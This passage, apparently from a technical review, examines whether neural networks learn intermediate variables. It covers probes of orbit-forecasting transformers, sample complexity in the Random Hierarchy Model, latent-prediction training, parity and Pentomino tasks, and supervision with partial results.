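Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it was. In a simulation of exploding stars, networks trained to predict the next state did badly, and probes for the internal energy reached a correlation of at most about 0.2 when the networks' weights were frozen. Fine-tuning all the weights raised the correlation to 0.71, because the network learned the energy from the new labels.

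These results show that a failure after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the original model lacked the information. But the comparison changes the data as well as the method, since the frozen probe learned from 10,000 orbits from the same broad range as the original training data. Narrow data also can't explain all of Vafa and colleagues' results. Their test of force strength used thousands of systems with different star masses, and the predictions still didn't follow Newton's law.

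The frozen probe's output only roughly matches an inverse-square law. Symbolic regression on that output gave several formulas. The best one combined 0.1/r² with a leftover sine term, and the two simpler ones had no 1/r² term. On the real solar system, the correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and the average error was about 70% for Uranus.

The two replies also judge similar numbers differently. Internò and colleagues count a correlation of 0.91, which corresponds to an R² of at most about 0.83, as recovering the force, while Liu and colleagues describe an R² of 0.9 as only partial success. The teams agree that a standard transformer contains approximate information about force, but disagree about how exact that information must be to count as a law.

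### Does a readable force count as a learned one?

A variable may be decodable from a model without guiding it on new tasks. Whether the model has learned that variable depends on what "learned" is meant to explain. A probe can show that a model encodes the force, but the argument from prediction also requires the model to use it. Neither reply tested this by editing the encoded force and checking whether the forecast changed accordingly.

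Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, ran this kind of test on other physical quantities, using small networks that predict the next state of a system from its full current state. One quantity was the angular momentum of an orbiting planet, which stays constant along the orbit and underlies Kepler's equal-areas rule. A linear probe recovered it with an R² of 0.99. They then replaced its value in the activations with the value from another orbit. The resulting changes in the forecast correlated at only 0.04 with the change in angular momentum. Energy in a swinging pendulum gave a similar result, with an R² of 1.00 and a correlation of −0.01.

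This makes sense because the position and velocity already determine the next state, so a network doesn't need to calculate a conserved quantity first. But each edit changed only one direction, and Liao and Cao found that networks can store such a quantity in several directions at once. So an edit may miss a real effect, as happened with the belief probes on Mess3. Also, unlike energy and angular momentum, force directly determines how the velocity changes.

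A probe can score perfectly even when the model of motion is wrong. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) gave a controller the exact state of a simulated cart and pole but added errors to the rule for how the state changes. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, but the controller performed worse.

Poor performance on new tasks also doesn't reliably show that a model leaves a variable unused. Editing Othello-GPT's internal board changed its predicted moves as the rules require, so that model uses the board. Yet Vafa and colleagues' Othello transformer, trained on the same kind of task, scored poorly on the inductive bias probe. The probe uses random labels for whole boards, which is an unusual task. The same transformer did much better on the more natural task of telling which colour had more discs. It was right 96% of the time, compared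 with 75% for an untrained transformer given the same further training.

The evidence on orbits supports a weaker claim than either reply makes. A transformer trained to forecast orbits contains approximate information about force, but nobody has shown that it uses force to forecast. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the shape of the orbit is more useful when the model can see a long history. Shape is a more accurate substitute for force than magnetization was for vortices on large grids, because an ellipse describes these orbits exactly.

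How well a model can learn forces from a few labels also depends on how it was trained to forecast. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained several transformers, each about the size of Vafa and colleagues', on 100,000 simulated orbits, then fine-tuned each on 25 force labels per orbit. They measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are perpendicular. The standard transformer averaged 0.34. A version that predicted positions relative to the star, and was also trained to predict how its own internal activity would change as the planet moved, averaged 0.54. The added task used no force labels.

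The direction of the force is the easy part, because the force always points at the star and its direction doesn't depend on any mass. A low score on direction therefore suggests that the standard transformer has trouble with relative positions, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that its spatial map is poor. However, on ordinary orbits, the model with the best force directions had more than twice the forecast error of a version that calculated distances and relative motion between bodies (0.140 compared with 0.063, in squared Earth–Sun distances).

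## Layered artificial data: how many examples each hidden level costs

The cases so far don't show how much harder it becomes to find an intermediate variable as the gap between input and outcome grows. To measure this, researchers need data in which they can set the number of hidden levels. They can then count the training examples a network needs to find those levels, a number learning theorists call the sample complexity. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-studied data of this kind, the Random Hierarchy Model.

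The model starts with a label, which is the outcome. It replaces the label with s symbols, replaces each of those with s symbols from the next level's vocabulary, and continues through L levels. The bottom level is the input, which has s^L symbols. Every symbol has m equally likely expansions, which the researchers call synonyms. They choose each symbol's set of expansions at random once for each dataset. No two symbols share an expansion, so each group of s symbols determines the symbol above it.

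Here is a tiny set of rules with two labels, two levels and two synonyms per symbol:

| Symbol | Expansions |
|---|---|
| Label 1 | AC or BA |
| Label 2 | BC or CB |
| A | xy or zx |
| B | yy or xz |
| C | zz or yx |

To produce an example with label 1, the model might expand 1 into BA, then B into xz and A into zx. This gives a tree with 1 at the top, B and A in the middle, and xzzx at the bottom. A network is given only "xzzx" and the label. The hidden symbols A, B and C are the intermediate variables it is expected to learn.

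Each label here has only eight possible inputs, so a network could memorise them all. But the number grows very quickly with depth. With m = 8, s = 2 and L = 5, an input has 32 symbols and each label has 8^31 possible inputs.

### Grouping synonyms

A learner can discover the hidden symbols by counting. In the small example, suppose both labels are equally common and the learner looks only at the first two letters of each input.

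| First two letters | Hidden symbol | Share of inputs with label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| xy | A | 100% |
| zx | A | 100% |
| yy | B | 50% |
| xz | B | 50% |
| zz | C | 0% |
| yx | C | 0% |

Synonyms have the same share because the choice between them affects nothing else in the tree. The learner can therefore sort the six pairs into three groups without having seen A, B or C. It can then replace each pair with its group, which shortens the input from four symbols to two, and repeat the procedure one level up.

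Gradient descent can do this counting. Cagnetta and colleagues analysed a simplified network with one hidden layer that sees a single group of s symbols. The first training step changes a hidden unit's weight for the group μ in proportion to

Σ_α a_α [N(μ, α)/P − N(μ)/(n_c P)],

where P is the number of training examples, n_c is the number of labels, N(μ) counts the examples that contain μ, N(μ, α) counts those that also have label α, and a_α is the unit's output weight for that label. With enough examples, synonyms have nearly the same counts and so receive nearly the same change. The unit then responds to them in the same way.

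To see whether deep networks also group synonyms, the researchers trained convolutional networks with L + 1 layers on many versions of the data. Error on new inputs stayed near the level of random guessing for small training sets and fell steeply once the set reached about n_c × m^L examples. Vocabulary size did not affect this threshold.

They then replaced every lowest-level group in an input x with a random synonym to get x′, and measured each layer's sensitivity to the swap,

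S = average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² / average of ‖f(x) − f(y)‖²,

where f is the layer's activity and y is an unrelated input. A value near 1 means that swapping synonyms changes the activity about as much as changing the whole input, and a value near 0 means that the layer ignores the swap. From the second layer onwards, the sensitivity fell to near 0 at the same n_c × m^L examples at which the networks learned the task. Swaps one level higher stopped mattering from the third layer onwards, and so on up the tree.

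This is better evidence than a successful probe, because a probe can find the symbol A in a layer that also records whether A appeared as xy or zx, and the network might rely on that detail. In these networks, the second layer discards the detail, so the layers above it can only use the group.

### What another level costs

Each further level makes labels harder to trace because it adds another random choice. Take m = 8, s = 2 and L = 5 again, with eight labels and eight symbols at each level. From a given label, 8^5 = 32,768 sequences of choices lead to the pair at any one position. There are 64 possible pairs, so each results from about 512 sequences. Because the rules are random, the actual number varies from pair to pair by about √512, or 4%, and only these small differences link a pair to the label.

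To detect differences of 4%, a learner needs roughly 512 examples of every pair with every label. That makes 512 × 64 × 8 = 262,144 examples, or n_c × m^L. One more level would multiply both the number of sequences and the required examples by 8.

Leaving out the number of labels, the deep network needs about m^L = 32,768 examples. This number grows exponentially with the number of levels but only polynomially with the length of the input. Here it equals 32³, the cube of the number of symbols in the input.

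Shallow networks need far more examples. Cagnetta and colleagues found that networks with a single hidden layer needed a sizeable share of all possible inputs, which suggests a sample complexity of about m^(s^L), or 8^32 (roughly 8 × 10^28) in the example. They measured this only for inputs of four symbols, so the figure for 32 symbols is an extrapolation. Depth alone does not remove the problem, because deep networks also needed exponentially many examples when the researchers trained them in a way that prevents them from learning new features.

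*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proved that a deep convolutional network with L layers can learn the task from about m^L examples, apart from factors that grow more slowly. The claim about shallow networks still rests on experiments and informal arguments.

In the proof, the layers train one after another from the bottom up, each learning to predict the label from the first group of s symbols at its level. For every group μ, the layer learns approximately

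q(μ) = (probability of label 1 given μ, probability of label 2 given μ, …).

In the small example, xy and zx both become (1, 0), yy and xz become (½, ½), and zz and yx become (0, 1). The network cannot recover the name A from inputs and labels alone, but it learns a substitute, (1, 0), that carries the same information and can replace A in every later computation.

The proof assumes that the network's design already matches the tree, with layers that divide the input into groups of the right size. It also assumes that groups with different parents lead to sufficiently different label probabilities. Ren and colleagues show that randomly drawn rules very probably satisfy the second condition, at least for one range of vocabulary sizes and depths. The proof does not cover ordinary training, which was used in the 2023 experiments and changes all the layers at once.

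### Predicting tokens

A model can also learn the hierarchy without labels, by predicting some of the input's tokens from others. It learns the lowest groups first and the highest ones last, because tokens are at the bottom of the tree. The order of difficulty is reversed when a model predicts the label, which is at the top, so the lowest groups are furthest from it and need the most examples. A network with enough data to learn those groups can learn the rest too, and the 2023 networks did learn all the levels at about the same training set size.

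In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) observed this order in a transformer trained to predict the next token. Their data also had five levels, eight expansions per symbol and two symbols per expansion, with a vocabulary of 32. The loss on the last token fell in steps, and each plateau matched the calculated loss of a model that uses the rules up to some level and treats larger blocks as unrelated.

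They also modeled the trained network's activations as a sum of separate codes, one for each token and hidden symbol. In the first layer, the activations at the second position represented the hidden symbol above the first two tokens, and in the second layer, the activations at the fourth position represented the symbol above the first four. Layers and levels matched less closely further up, where the third layer already contained part of what the researchers had expected only in the fourth.

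In *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026) explain the rising number of examples needed by counting the rules between a group and the token it helps predict. Each rule allows m synonyms, which weakens the connection and multiplies the number of examples needed by m. For the lowest groups, the path to a token in a neighbouring group passes through three rules: one up to the group's hidden symbol, one linking this symbol to its neighbour, and one down to the token. This requires about v × m³ examples, where v is the vocabulary size.

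Once the model has found the first hidden symbols, it can use them as context for finding the next ones, but it still has to predict a raw token, which is now one rule further away. Finding the hidden symbols at level ℓ therefore takes about v × m^(ℓ+2) examples, and the highest level below the label takes about v × m^(L+1).

### Predicting latent representations

These extra examples are unnecessary if the target moves up the tree along with the context. Once a model has found the first hidden symbols, it can predict a neighbouring hidden symbol instead of a token. The path again passes through only three rules, as it does at every later level. Learning the whole hierarchy below the label then takes about v × m³ examples, however deep it is.

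Korchinski and colleagues prove this for an algorithm that works level by level. For each group, it estimates the probabilities of a neighbouring symbol. It then merges groups with similar probabilities, replaces them with new symbols and repeats the process. The proof assumes that different hidden symbols lead to clearly different probabilities. The result depends only logarithmically on the number of levels. In tests with five levels, the number of examples needed grew as m to the power 3.1 ± 0.3.

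The table compares the methods for m = 8, s = 2 and L = 5, leaving out constants, the number of labels and the size of the vocabulary.

| Model and target | Scaling | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow network, label | m^(s^L) | 8^32 |
| Deep network, tokens | m^(L+1) | 262,144 |
| Deep network, label | m^L | 32,768 |
| Latent prediction | m³ | 512 |

The figures of 512 and 262,144 are for comparing growth rates, not realistic totals. The vocabulary has to be larger than eight symbols, because with eight the rules would use all 64 possible pairs, every input would be equally likely, and no token would help predict another. With 16 symbols, the formulas give 8,192 examples for latent prediction and about 4.2 million for token prediction. Latent prediction also doesn't identify which groups at the top share a label, so it needs about v × m labelled examples at the end, or 128 in this case.

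An existing training method, data2vec, seems to learn the levels in this way without separate stages. It uses two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. The student receives an input with some tokens hidden and has to predict the teacher's internal activity for the complete input. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's. At first the teacher's activity mostly reflects the hidden tokens themselves, so the student learns the lowest groups. As the teacher's weights follow, its activity begins to represent those groups, and the student then has to predict them too.

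On data with four levels, the number of examples that data2vec needed grew as m^2.8, with an uncertainty of about 0.4 in the exponent. Transformers of the same size that learned to fill in the hidden tokens needed more, with the number growing as m^(L+1). The student's activity became less sensitive to swapping synonyms at all three hidden levels once the training set reached about v × m³ examples. The explanation for data2vec is less secure than the proof for the level-by-level algorithm, because it assumes that gradient descent learns any correlation as soon as there are enough examples to detect it.

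The earlier taxi and orbit models also benefited from the extra task of predicting their own internal activity, but neither experiment measured how many examples this saved.

### When a hierarchy is not learnable

All these savings depend on correlations between low-level groups and whatever the model has to predict. For supervised learning, the groups must correlate with the label. Random rules nearly always produce some correlation by chance, but it is possible to choose rules that produce none. Suppose there are three labels with these expansions:

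| Label | Expansions |
|---|---|
| 1 | AA, BB or CC |
| 2 | AB, BC or CA |
| 3 | AC, BA or CB |

Each hidden symbol appears equally often in each position under every label. Any pair of letters at the bottom is therefore equally common under all three labels, so counting pairs can't separate A from B. The tree is as structured as before, and a network that represented the hidden symbols could still work out the label.

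Cagnetta and colleagues tested deep convolutional networks on data without these correlations. Parity is the case with two symbols and two labels. Even when trained on more than 90% of all possible inputs, the networks often did little better than guessing on the rest, particularly with more than two symbols.

Correlations can also be present but fade too quickly with depth. In *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions*, Li and Mossel (2025) study the noise sensitivity of functions that combine separate groups of independent inputs, then combine the results, and so on. A function is noise sensitive if giving each input a small chance of being redrawn at random leaves the new outcome almost unrelated to the old one.

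Suppose the old and new inputs have a correlation of ρ, and that a fraction ε of the variation in each component's output can't be explained by any weighted sum of its inputs. For inputs with two possible values, the correlation after one level is at most

(1 − ε)ρ + ερ².

This is less than ρ whenever ε > 0 and 0 < ρ < 1. Repeating the step makes the correlation shrink exponentially with depth. The components don't have to be chosen carefully or resemble one another for this to happen.

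A majority vote among three yes-or-no inputs is a mild example, since a weighted sum explains three-quarters of the variation in its result. Each level of votes changes a correlation of ρ to exactly ¾ρ + ¼ρ³. If every input has a 10% chance of being redrawn, the correlation starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.55 after five levels and 0.17 after ten.

Functions that combine only a few inputs at a time barely correlate with a noise-sensitive outcome, so a partly learned detector hardly lowers the loss. Li and Mossel combine their theorem with earlier results on fully connected networks whose starting weights treat all inputs alike. They show that such a network, trained by noisy gradient descent, does little better than guessing unless the training effort grows exponentially with the depth of the hierarchy.

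A hierarchy over n inputs has at most log₂ n levels, so effort that is exponential in depth may be only polynomial in n, as m^L is. This limit on effort becomes exponential in n when the components have no correlation with weighted sums of their inputs, as in parity. For learners that use only averages over the data, Li and Mossel also prove limits that grow faster than any polynomial on a harder problem, in which the learner doesn't know which inputs matter and the labels need not follow the hierarchy exactly.

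The theorem does not cover some hierarchies. If intermediate values can carry two pieces of information, each component can pass on its first input unchanged alongside a majority vote, so the final outcome reveals the very first input however many levels there are. Li and Mossel also point out that recent proofs of successful learning concern a different setting, in which the inputs depend on each other and the outcome is stable under noise. Even when the data is hierarchical, training can therefore find the intermediate variables only if enough information about the outcome is preserved from one level to the next.

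### How closely real data fit the model

The original model is much simpler than language because every expansion has the same length, which fixes the boundaries between groups, and no group has two possible parents. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) relaxes both restrictions. A symbol can expand into two or three others, so a network has to determine whether "xy" is a complete group or the start of a longer one. Similarly, "the complex houses" could be a noun phrase or a noun followed by a verb.

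The number of examples needed still grew as a power of the number of rules and the vocabulary size, in both convolutional networks and transformers. The networks could resolve the ambiguity because the correct groups correlate with the label. But all branches in this version have the same number of levels. Korchinski and colleagues note that their theory also lacks two other features of language: rules that depend on context, and rules that can apply inside their own output, as when one of Elman's relative clauses contains another.

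The model's numerical predictions are hard to check on real data because nobody knows m or L. Cagnetta and colleagues made a rough estimate for CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They assumed three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, for which n_c × m^L gives roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples, and they consider this comparable to what modern networks need. They chose values that seemed reasonable, and the resulting range is so wide that the agreement is weak evidence for the model.

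*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts how fast the loss of GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models falls with more training data on two collections of text. It uses only two measurements taken directly from text: how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. Its success supports the idea that correlations determine how much data a model needs. It doesn't show that text has a hierarchy like the artificial one, because the calculation uses no model of hidden levels.

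In *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, Favero (2025) looked for signs of the hierarchy itself. He used layered artificial data to predict an abrupt change, or phase transition, in how diffusion models generate data by removing noise. Experiments with images and text confirmed the prediction.

Cagnetta and Acevedo tested another prediction, that deeper layers should represent variables that stay the same over longer stretches of text. In five language models, they counted how many consecutive tokens each sparse-autoencoder feature stayed active. The typical length of these runs increased with depth, then levelled off or fell slightly in the last quarter of the layers. The increase largely disappeared when they shuffled the tokens' positions, so it did not occur just because deeper features are active more often. A hierarchy would produce this pattern, but so would a model that first identifies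 words and then the topic, without any intermediate levels of rules.

Removing one long-lasting feature from the activations reduced the similarity between activations at different positions by 3% to 13%, compared with less than 1% for a feature that was active only briefly. This is partly true by definition, because two activations that share a feature become less similar when one of them loses it. The experiment didn't test whether the models need these features to predict text.

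Korchinski and colleagues suggest testing their theory more directly by training data2vec and a next-token predictor of the same design on increasing amounts of data. They expect the two models to differ sharply when data is scarce and to learn the same latent representations when it is abundant.

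## Parity and Pentomino: outcomes that reveal nothing about the intermediate step

Parity is whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd or even. It is the extreme case of data whose parts don't correlate with the outcome. Changing any one bit changes the answer, so a learner given all the other bits can still only guess, as in the circuit of equal pairs.

The task is harder still when the learner must also find which bits matter. Suppose the input has eight bits and the outcome is the parity of four of them. There are 70 ways to choose the four, and any two of the resulting rules agree on exactly half of all inputs. For example, the parity of bits 1, 2, 3 and 4 equals the parity of bits 1, 2, 3 and 5 only when bits 4 and 5 are the same. A learner that has found three of the right bits and one wrong one therefore predicts no better than a learner that has found none.

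### Why gradient descent gets almost no signal

Let h(x) be the right answer, +1 for even parity and −1 for odd, and let f(x) be the network's output. With a squared-error loss, the only part of the gradient for a weight w that depends on the right answers is proportional to

average of h(x) × ∂f(x)/∂w,

where the average covers all inputs. This measures how well the answers correlate with the network's sensitivity to w. Different parity rules are uncorrelated with each other, so one pattern of sensitivity can't correlate strongly with many of them. Across all the candidate rules h,

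Σ_h (average of h(x) × ∂f(x)/∂w)² ≤ average of (∂f(x)/∂w)².

With 70 rules, the average rule's share of the right-hand side is at most 1/70. With 32 bits, of which 16 matter, there are about 601 million rules, and the signal for an average rule is at most about 1/24,500 of the typical size of ∂f/∂w. Training usually estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples. With a batch of 32, the estimate's random error is more than 4,000 times the signal, so the gradient looks nearly the same whichever 16 bits matter. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) uses a bound of this kind to prove that some learners need exponentially many steps.

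### Regularities that appear only after recoding

In *Trading Spaces*, Clark and Thornton (1993) saw parity as the purest example of a much wider class of problems. They illustrated the class with six training examples, each with two inputs and one output.

| First input | Second input | Difference | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
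| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first input alone is useless, since each of its values occurs equally often with both outputs. The second input helps a little, because the output is 1 in two of the three cases where the second input is 2. But a learner that replaces the two inputs with their difference can predict the output perfectly, because the output is 1 exactly when the difference is 1. Clark and Thornton call a regularity type-1 if it shows up as a frequency in the raw data, and type-2 if it shows up only after some recoding. Most problems have both types, but parity has only type-2 regularities.

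In a longer example, the input describes two poker hands and the outcome is which hand wins. Almost no single card predicts this. A learner that can only subtract numbers and test whether they are equal can still detect a straight, because the four differences between successive cards are all 1. It can then use "straight" as a new input, which makes the remaining problem simpler. "Straight" is an intermediate representation, and the difficulty is finding it. The raw data contain a limited number of frequencies to check, but the possible recodings are unlimited, so Clark and Thornton doubted that any general-purpose algorithm could search them reliably.

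Researchers tested gradient descent by training small networks on 12 of the 16 possible four-bit inputs and holding back the other four. In 32 runs with various designs, the networks usually learned the training cases perfectly within 1,000 passes but did little better than guessing on the held-back ones. One reason is that the inputs most similar to a held-back case differ from it in one bit, so they all have the opposite answer, and a network that generalizes from similar cases will get parity wrong. Twelve examples are also very few, and they don't rule out other answers for the four held-back inputs.

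Clark and Thornton thought that problems of this type were common, because many useful rules concern relations between inputs. For example, a simple robot that should approach small objects and avoid large ones needs the ratio between an object's apparent width and its apparent closeness. They proposed learning in stages, as Elman's network did when it began with simple sentences. But they accepted that real problems are almost never purely type-2, which helps explain the cases in which networks succeeded. Part of a photograph gives some information about the scene, and in most of the layered artificial data, low-level groups correlate with the label, so training could find the recoding gradually.

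### Three shapes and one label

Twenty years later, Gülçehre and Bengio built a recoding problem out of images in *Knowledge Matters* (2013). Each image has 64 by 64 black or white pixels and contains three pentominoes, shapes made of five squares. The image divides into 64 blocks, and each shape appears in its own block, at one of two sizes and in one of four orientations. There are ten kinds of shape, and each image is labeled by whether all three of its shapes are the same kind.

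The expected intermediate variable is the kind of shape in each block. One block alone doesn't help predict the label, since any kind of shape can appear with either label. But two blocks with different shapes determine the label, so the task is less extreme than parity.

General-purpose learners did no better than chance. Gülçehre and Bengio then divided a network into two parts. The first part processes each block separately with the same weights and has 11 outputs per block: one for each kind of shape and one for an empty block. The second part receives all 704 outputs and predicts the label. They trained the first part to identify the shape in each block, using extra labels called hints, and then trained the second part on the first part's outputs. This network solved the task.

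The journal version, by Gülçehre and Bengio (2016), compares error rates on new images for training sets of three sizes.

| Learner | 20,000 images | 40,000 images | 80,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 48.6% | 49.4% | 49.9% |
| Ordinary fully connected network | 49.3% | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| Two-part network without hints | 48.6% | 36.0% | 12.4% |
| Two-part network with hints | 30.7% | 3.1% | 0.01% |

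A larger two-part network without hints, after a long search for good settings, reached 6.7% with 80,000 images. The two-part design therefore let the network learn most of the task from the final label, and the hints greatly reduced the number of images it needed. However, the design itself includes a good deal of human knowledge, because its blocks match the image blocks where the shapes appear.

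The two-part network needed hints for only one pass through the training images. After that pass, it still got 39% of new images wrong, but when Gülçehre and Bengio continued training with only the final label, the error fell to zero by the eighteenth pass. Training on the final label could therefore complete the solution from a good start. Similarly, a network that began with a vortex detector could keep it on large grids, although no network found one from a random start.

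Other experiments gave the network a symbolic description of each block instead of pixels. When the description contained only the kind of shape, a network with one hidden layer learned the task perfectly. The task was also learnable without error when the description listed the kind, orientation and size separately. The researchers then replaced the list with a single code for each of the 80 combinations of kind, orientation and size. This code contains the same information, but an ordinary network got 22.5% of new cases wrong. A network with a different type of hidden unit stayed at chance for about 120 passes before it solved the task. An intermediate representation therefore has to present the relevant information in a form the next step can easily use.

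This may explain why learning to reproduce the images didn't help. Gülçehre and Bengio trained a restricted Boltzmann machine on single blocks until it could generate valid pentominoes, then initialized the first part of a classifier with its weights. The classifier fit its training images perfectly but remained at chance on new ones. Generating a shape requires its orientation and size as much as its kind, so this training did not push the model to separate the kind from the rest.

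Gülçehre and Bengio connected their results to a theory about human culture, which holds that a person learning alone would rarely discover high-level abstractions and that people acquire them because others point them out. The experiments fit the theory, but they can support it only if the difficulty lies in the task and not in the training methods of the time.

### A solution without hints

Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, trained a small network on the Pentomino task using only the final label. The network had five layers of 32, 64, 12, 32 and 8 units. It reached 100% accuracy after training on 486,000 images, and 99% with the earlier training set of 80,000.

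None of the four changes to the training method concerns shapes. Batch normalization rescales each unit's activity so that its average and spread stay the same from one batch to the next. Exponential linear units, unlike the earlier units, let a gradient through when their input is negative. The Adam optimizer adjusts the step size separately for every weight. Xavier initialization sets the size of the starting weights so that signals neither fade nor grow too much as they pass through the layers.

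The earlier experiments already suggested that such details mattered. Gülçehre and Bengio had rescaled the activity between the two parts of their network in a similar way. In one test with a constant supply of new images, a network with this rescaling reached an error of 27.5% after about a million images, while a network without it was still at 50.1% after 1.6 million. Longer training also helped. Ramapuram and Webb rebuilt the original network and found that it began to make progress after more than 1,000 passes, whereas the original search for good settings had used 20.

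The difficulty that seemed to come from the Pentomino task therefore came largely from the training method. It is still unclear how the new network solved the task. Ramapuram and Webb describe the network as generic and fully connected, but don't say explicitly whether it still processed the image block by block. They also didn't check whether it represented the kinds of shape internally, so it may have learned some other variable that gives the same answers.

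They then proposed a harder task, All-Pairs, in which an image is "true" if every symbol can be paired with another of the same kind. This means each kind must appear an even number of times, so the task combines shape recognition with parity. On images with eight symbols of up to four kinds, standard image-recognition networks trained on 100 million examples did poorly. The best known of them, ResNet-34, averaged 79%.

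TypeNet, a network the researchers designed themselves, reached 100% in all ten runs. It compares every location with a set of learned templates and adds up the matches over the whole image, which makes it easy to count symbols. This design made the intermediate variable convenient to compute, but training still had to find the templates. With 14 symbols of up to seven kinds, TypeNet no longer solved the task completely. One such network made errors only on images that it wrongly classified as "true". Each of these images contained either an unpaired cross and an unpaired three-pointed star, or an unpaired theta and an unpaired phi. The cross looks like the star, and theta looks like phi, so the network had probably merged the similar symbols to some extent.

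### Partial parities as extra targets

Better training methods solved Pentomino, but changing the optimizer doesn't easily make parity learnable. Wies and colleagues proved that adding intermediate training targets can. In their task, the input has d bits and the outcome is the parity of an unknown half of them. During training, the model also has to predict the parity of each pair of relevant bits, then of each group of four, and so on up to the full set.

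With eight bits, there are only two partial results. Suppose the relevant bits are the first, third, fourth and seventh, and the input is 10110000.

| Prediction | What it depends on | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of bits 1 and 3 | 1 and 1 | 0 (even) |
| Parity of bits 4 and 7 | 1 and 0 | 1 (odd) |
| Parity of all four | The two results above, 0 and 1 | 1 (odd) |

The model processes the input one bit at a time. After the eighth bit, it has to predict the first partial result, 0. Whatever the model predicts, training then adds the correct value to the sequence, and the model has to predict the second partial result, 1. Training adds that value too, and the model predicts the final answer.

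Each prediction now depends on only two earlier entries. The parity of two bits is still a type-2 problem, since neither bit alone says anything about it. But with 32 input bits, there are only 496 possible pairs, compared with 601 million possible sets of 16. The gradient signal for the right pair is therefore small but detectable. The function itself is also simple. If s is the number of ones in a pair, then

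2s² − 4s + 1

is +1 when s is 0 or 2, and −1 when s is 1.

The theorem applies to a recurrent network of the type Elman used, with a large enough hidden layer. For such a network, the number of training steps needed to reach a given accuracy grows only polynomially with d when each target depends on a small, fixed number of earlier entries in this way.

After training, nobody corrects the model's partial results, so a mistake in one can affect later predictions. Wies and colleagues show that the final error rate is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual predictions. With 256 bits, the model makes 127 predictions. If each is wrong 0.1% of the time when the earlier results are correct, the final answer is wrong at most 12.7% of the time.

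They also trained 12-layer transformers on the task and counted the steps until accuracy on new inputs passed 60%.

| Input bits | With partial results | Without partial results |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 79 | 185 |
| 16 | 333 | 212,000 |
| 32 | 1,480 | No learning after 2 million |
| 64 | 11,000 | No learning after 100,000 |
| 128 | 58,000 | No learning after 100,000 |
| 256 | 720,000 | No learning after 100,000 |

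Without partial results, training took about five to eight times as many steps for every two extra bits, reaching 1.5 million steps for 18 bits. Accuracy stayed near 50% for most of training, then rose above 95% soon after passing 60%. This is what we would expect if a nearly complete solution is no more accurate than guessing.

### What the lower bound covers

The proof that learning without partial results takes exponentially many steps applies to learners that train a network by following the gradient averaged over all possible inputs, computed only to limited precision. The network's sensitivity to its weights must also grow no faster than polynomially with d. For nearly all choices of the relevant bits, such a learner's error rate stays close to 50% unless it takes exponentially many steps.

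The proof does not cover stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. Wies and colleagues note that this method can learn parities efficiently from specially constructed starting weights. The transformers in the table used it with ordinary random starting weights, so their failure is consistent with the theorem but not implied by it.

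The bound also doesn't apply to methods that don't use gradients. Each training example gives a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and the unknowns indicate which bits matter. A computer can solve these equations by Gaussian elimination after seeing only slightly more than d random examples. The data therefore contain enough information to identify the relevant bits, but the gradient carries very little of it. Elimination works only because its designer already knows that the rule is a parity, which is a strong hint.

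Wies and colleagues also prove, more generally, that any yes-or-no function computable in polynomial time becomes learnable in polynomially many steps if the targets include the output of every gate in a circuit that computes it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions are impossible for any polynomial-time learner to learn from the final answers alone, whether or not it uses gradients. However, someone who already has the circuit must supply the gate outputs. Wies and colleagues leave open whether a fixed number of partial results could give a similar advantage on parity.

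### Writing the steps down

In this setup, every partial result becomes part of the input for the next prediction. People do something similar when they work on paper. Oberlander (1997) argued in *Of ants and academics*, a reply to Clark and Thornton, that people often turn type-2 problems into type-1 problems by building representations outside their heads. A carried digit in a sum is a simple example. The first digit of the answer can depend on every digit in the two numbers, but once the carries are written down, each digit of the answer depends only on the two digits above it and one carry.

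Language models also benefit from training on intermediate steps. Wies and colleagues cite an experiment on adding eight-digit numbers in which a model was about 35% accurate when it learned to give the answer directly and over 99% accurate when the training examples included the intermediate calculations. They wrote their theorem to explain results like this one, though it covers a much simpler network.

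The steps in such training data come from people or from programs that people wrote. A model that learns to write "carry 1" has learned an intermediate variable because it was a training target, so its success doesn't support the claim that predicting outcomes is enough to produce one. The network also needs less capacity to hold the variable, since it can read it from the text. Models can do some steps without writing them, as in Anthropic's arithmetic experiment, though that model had probably seen such steps written out in its training text.

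When nobody supplies the intermediate steps, reinforcement learning can reward a model only for a correct final answer. This brings back the original problem, because if success requires every step to be right, an attempt with one mistake gets as little reward as a random attempt.

### Subgoals from predicting actions

A model can also learn the intermediate variable from a different outcome that visibly depends on it, then use it for the harder task. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) tried this in a grid world and with a simulated four-legged robot. The grid's 49 cells include four walls and eight coloured cells, and an agent moves one cell at a time. The agent must visit certain colours in order. The colours come in four fixed pairs, and visiting one pair is a subgoal.

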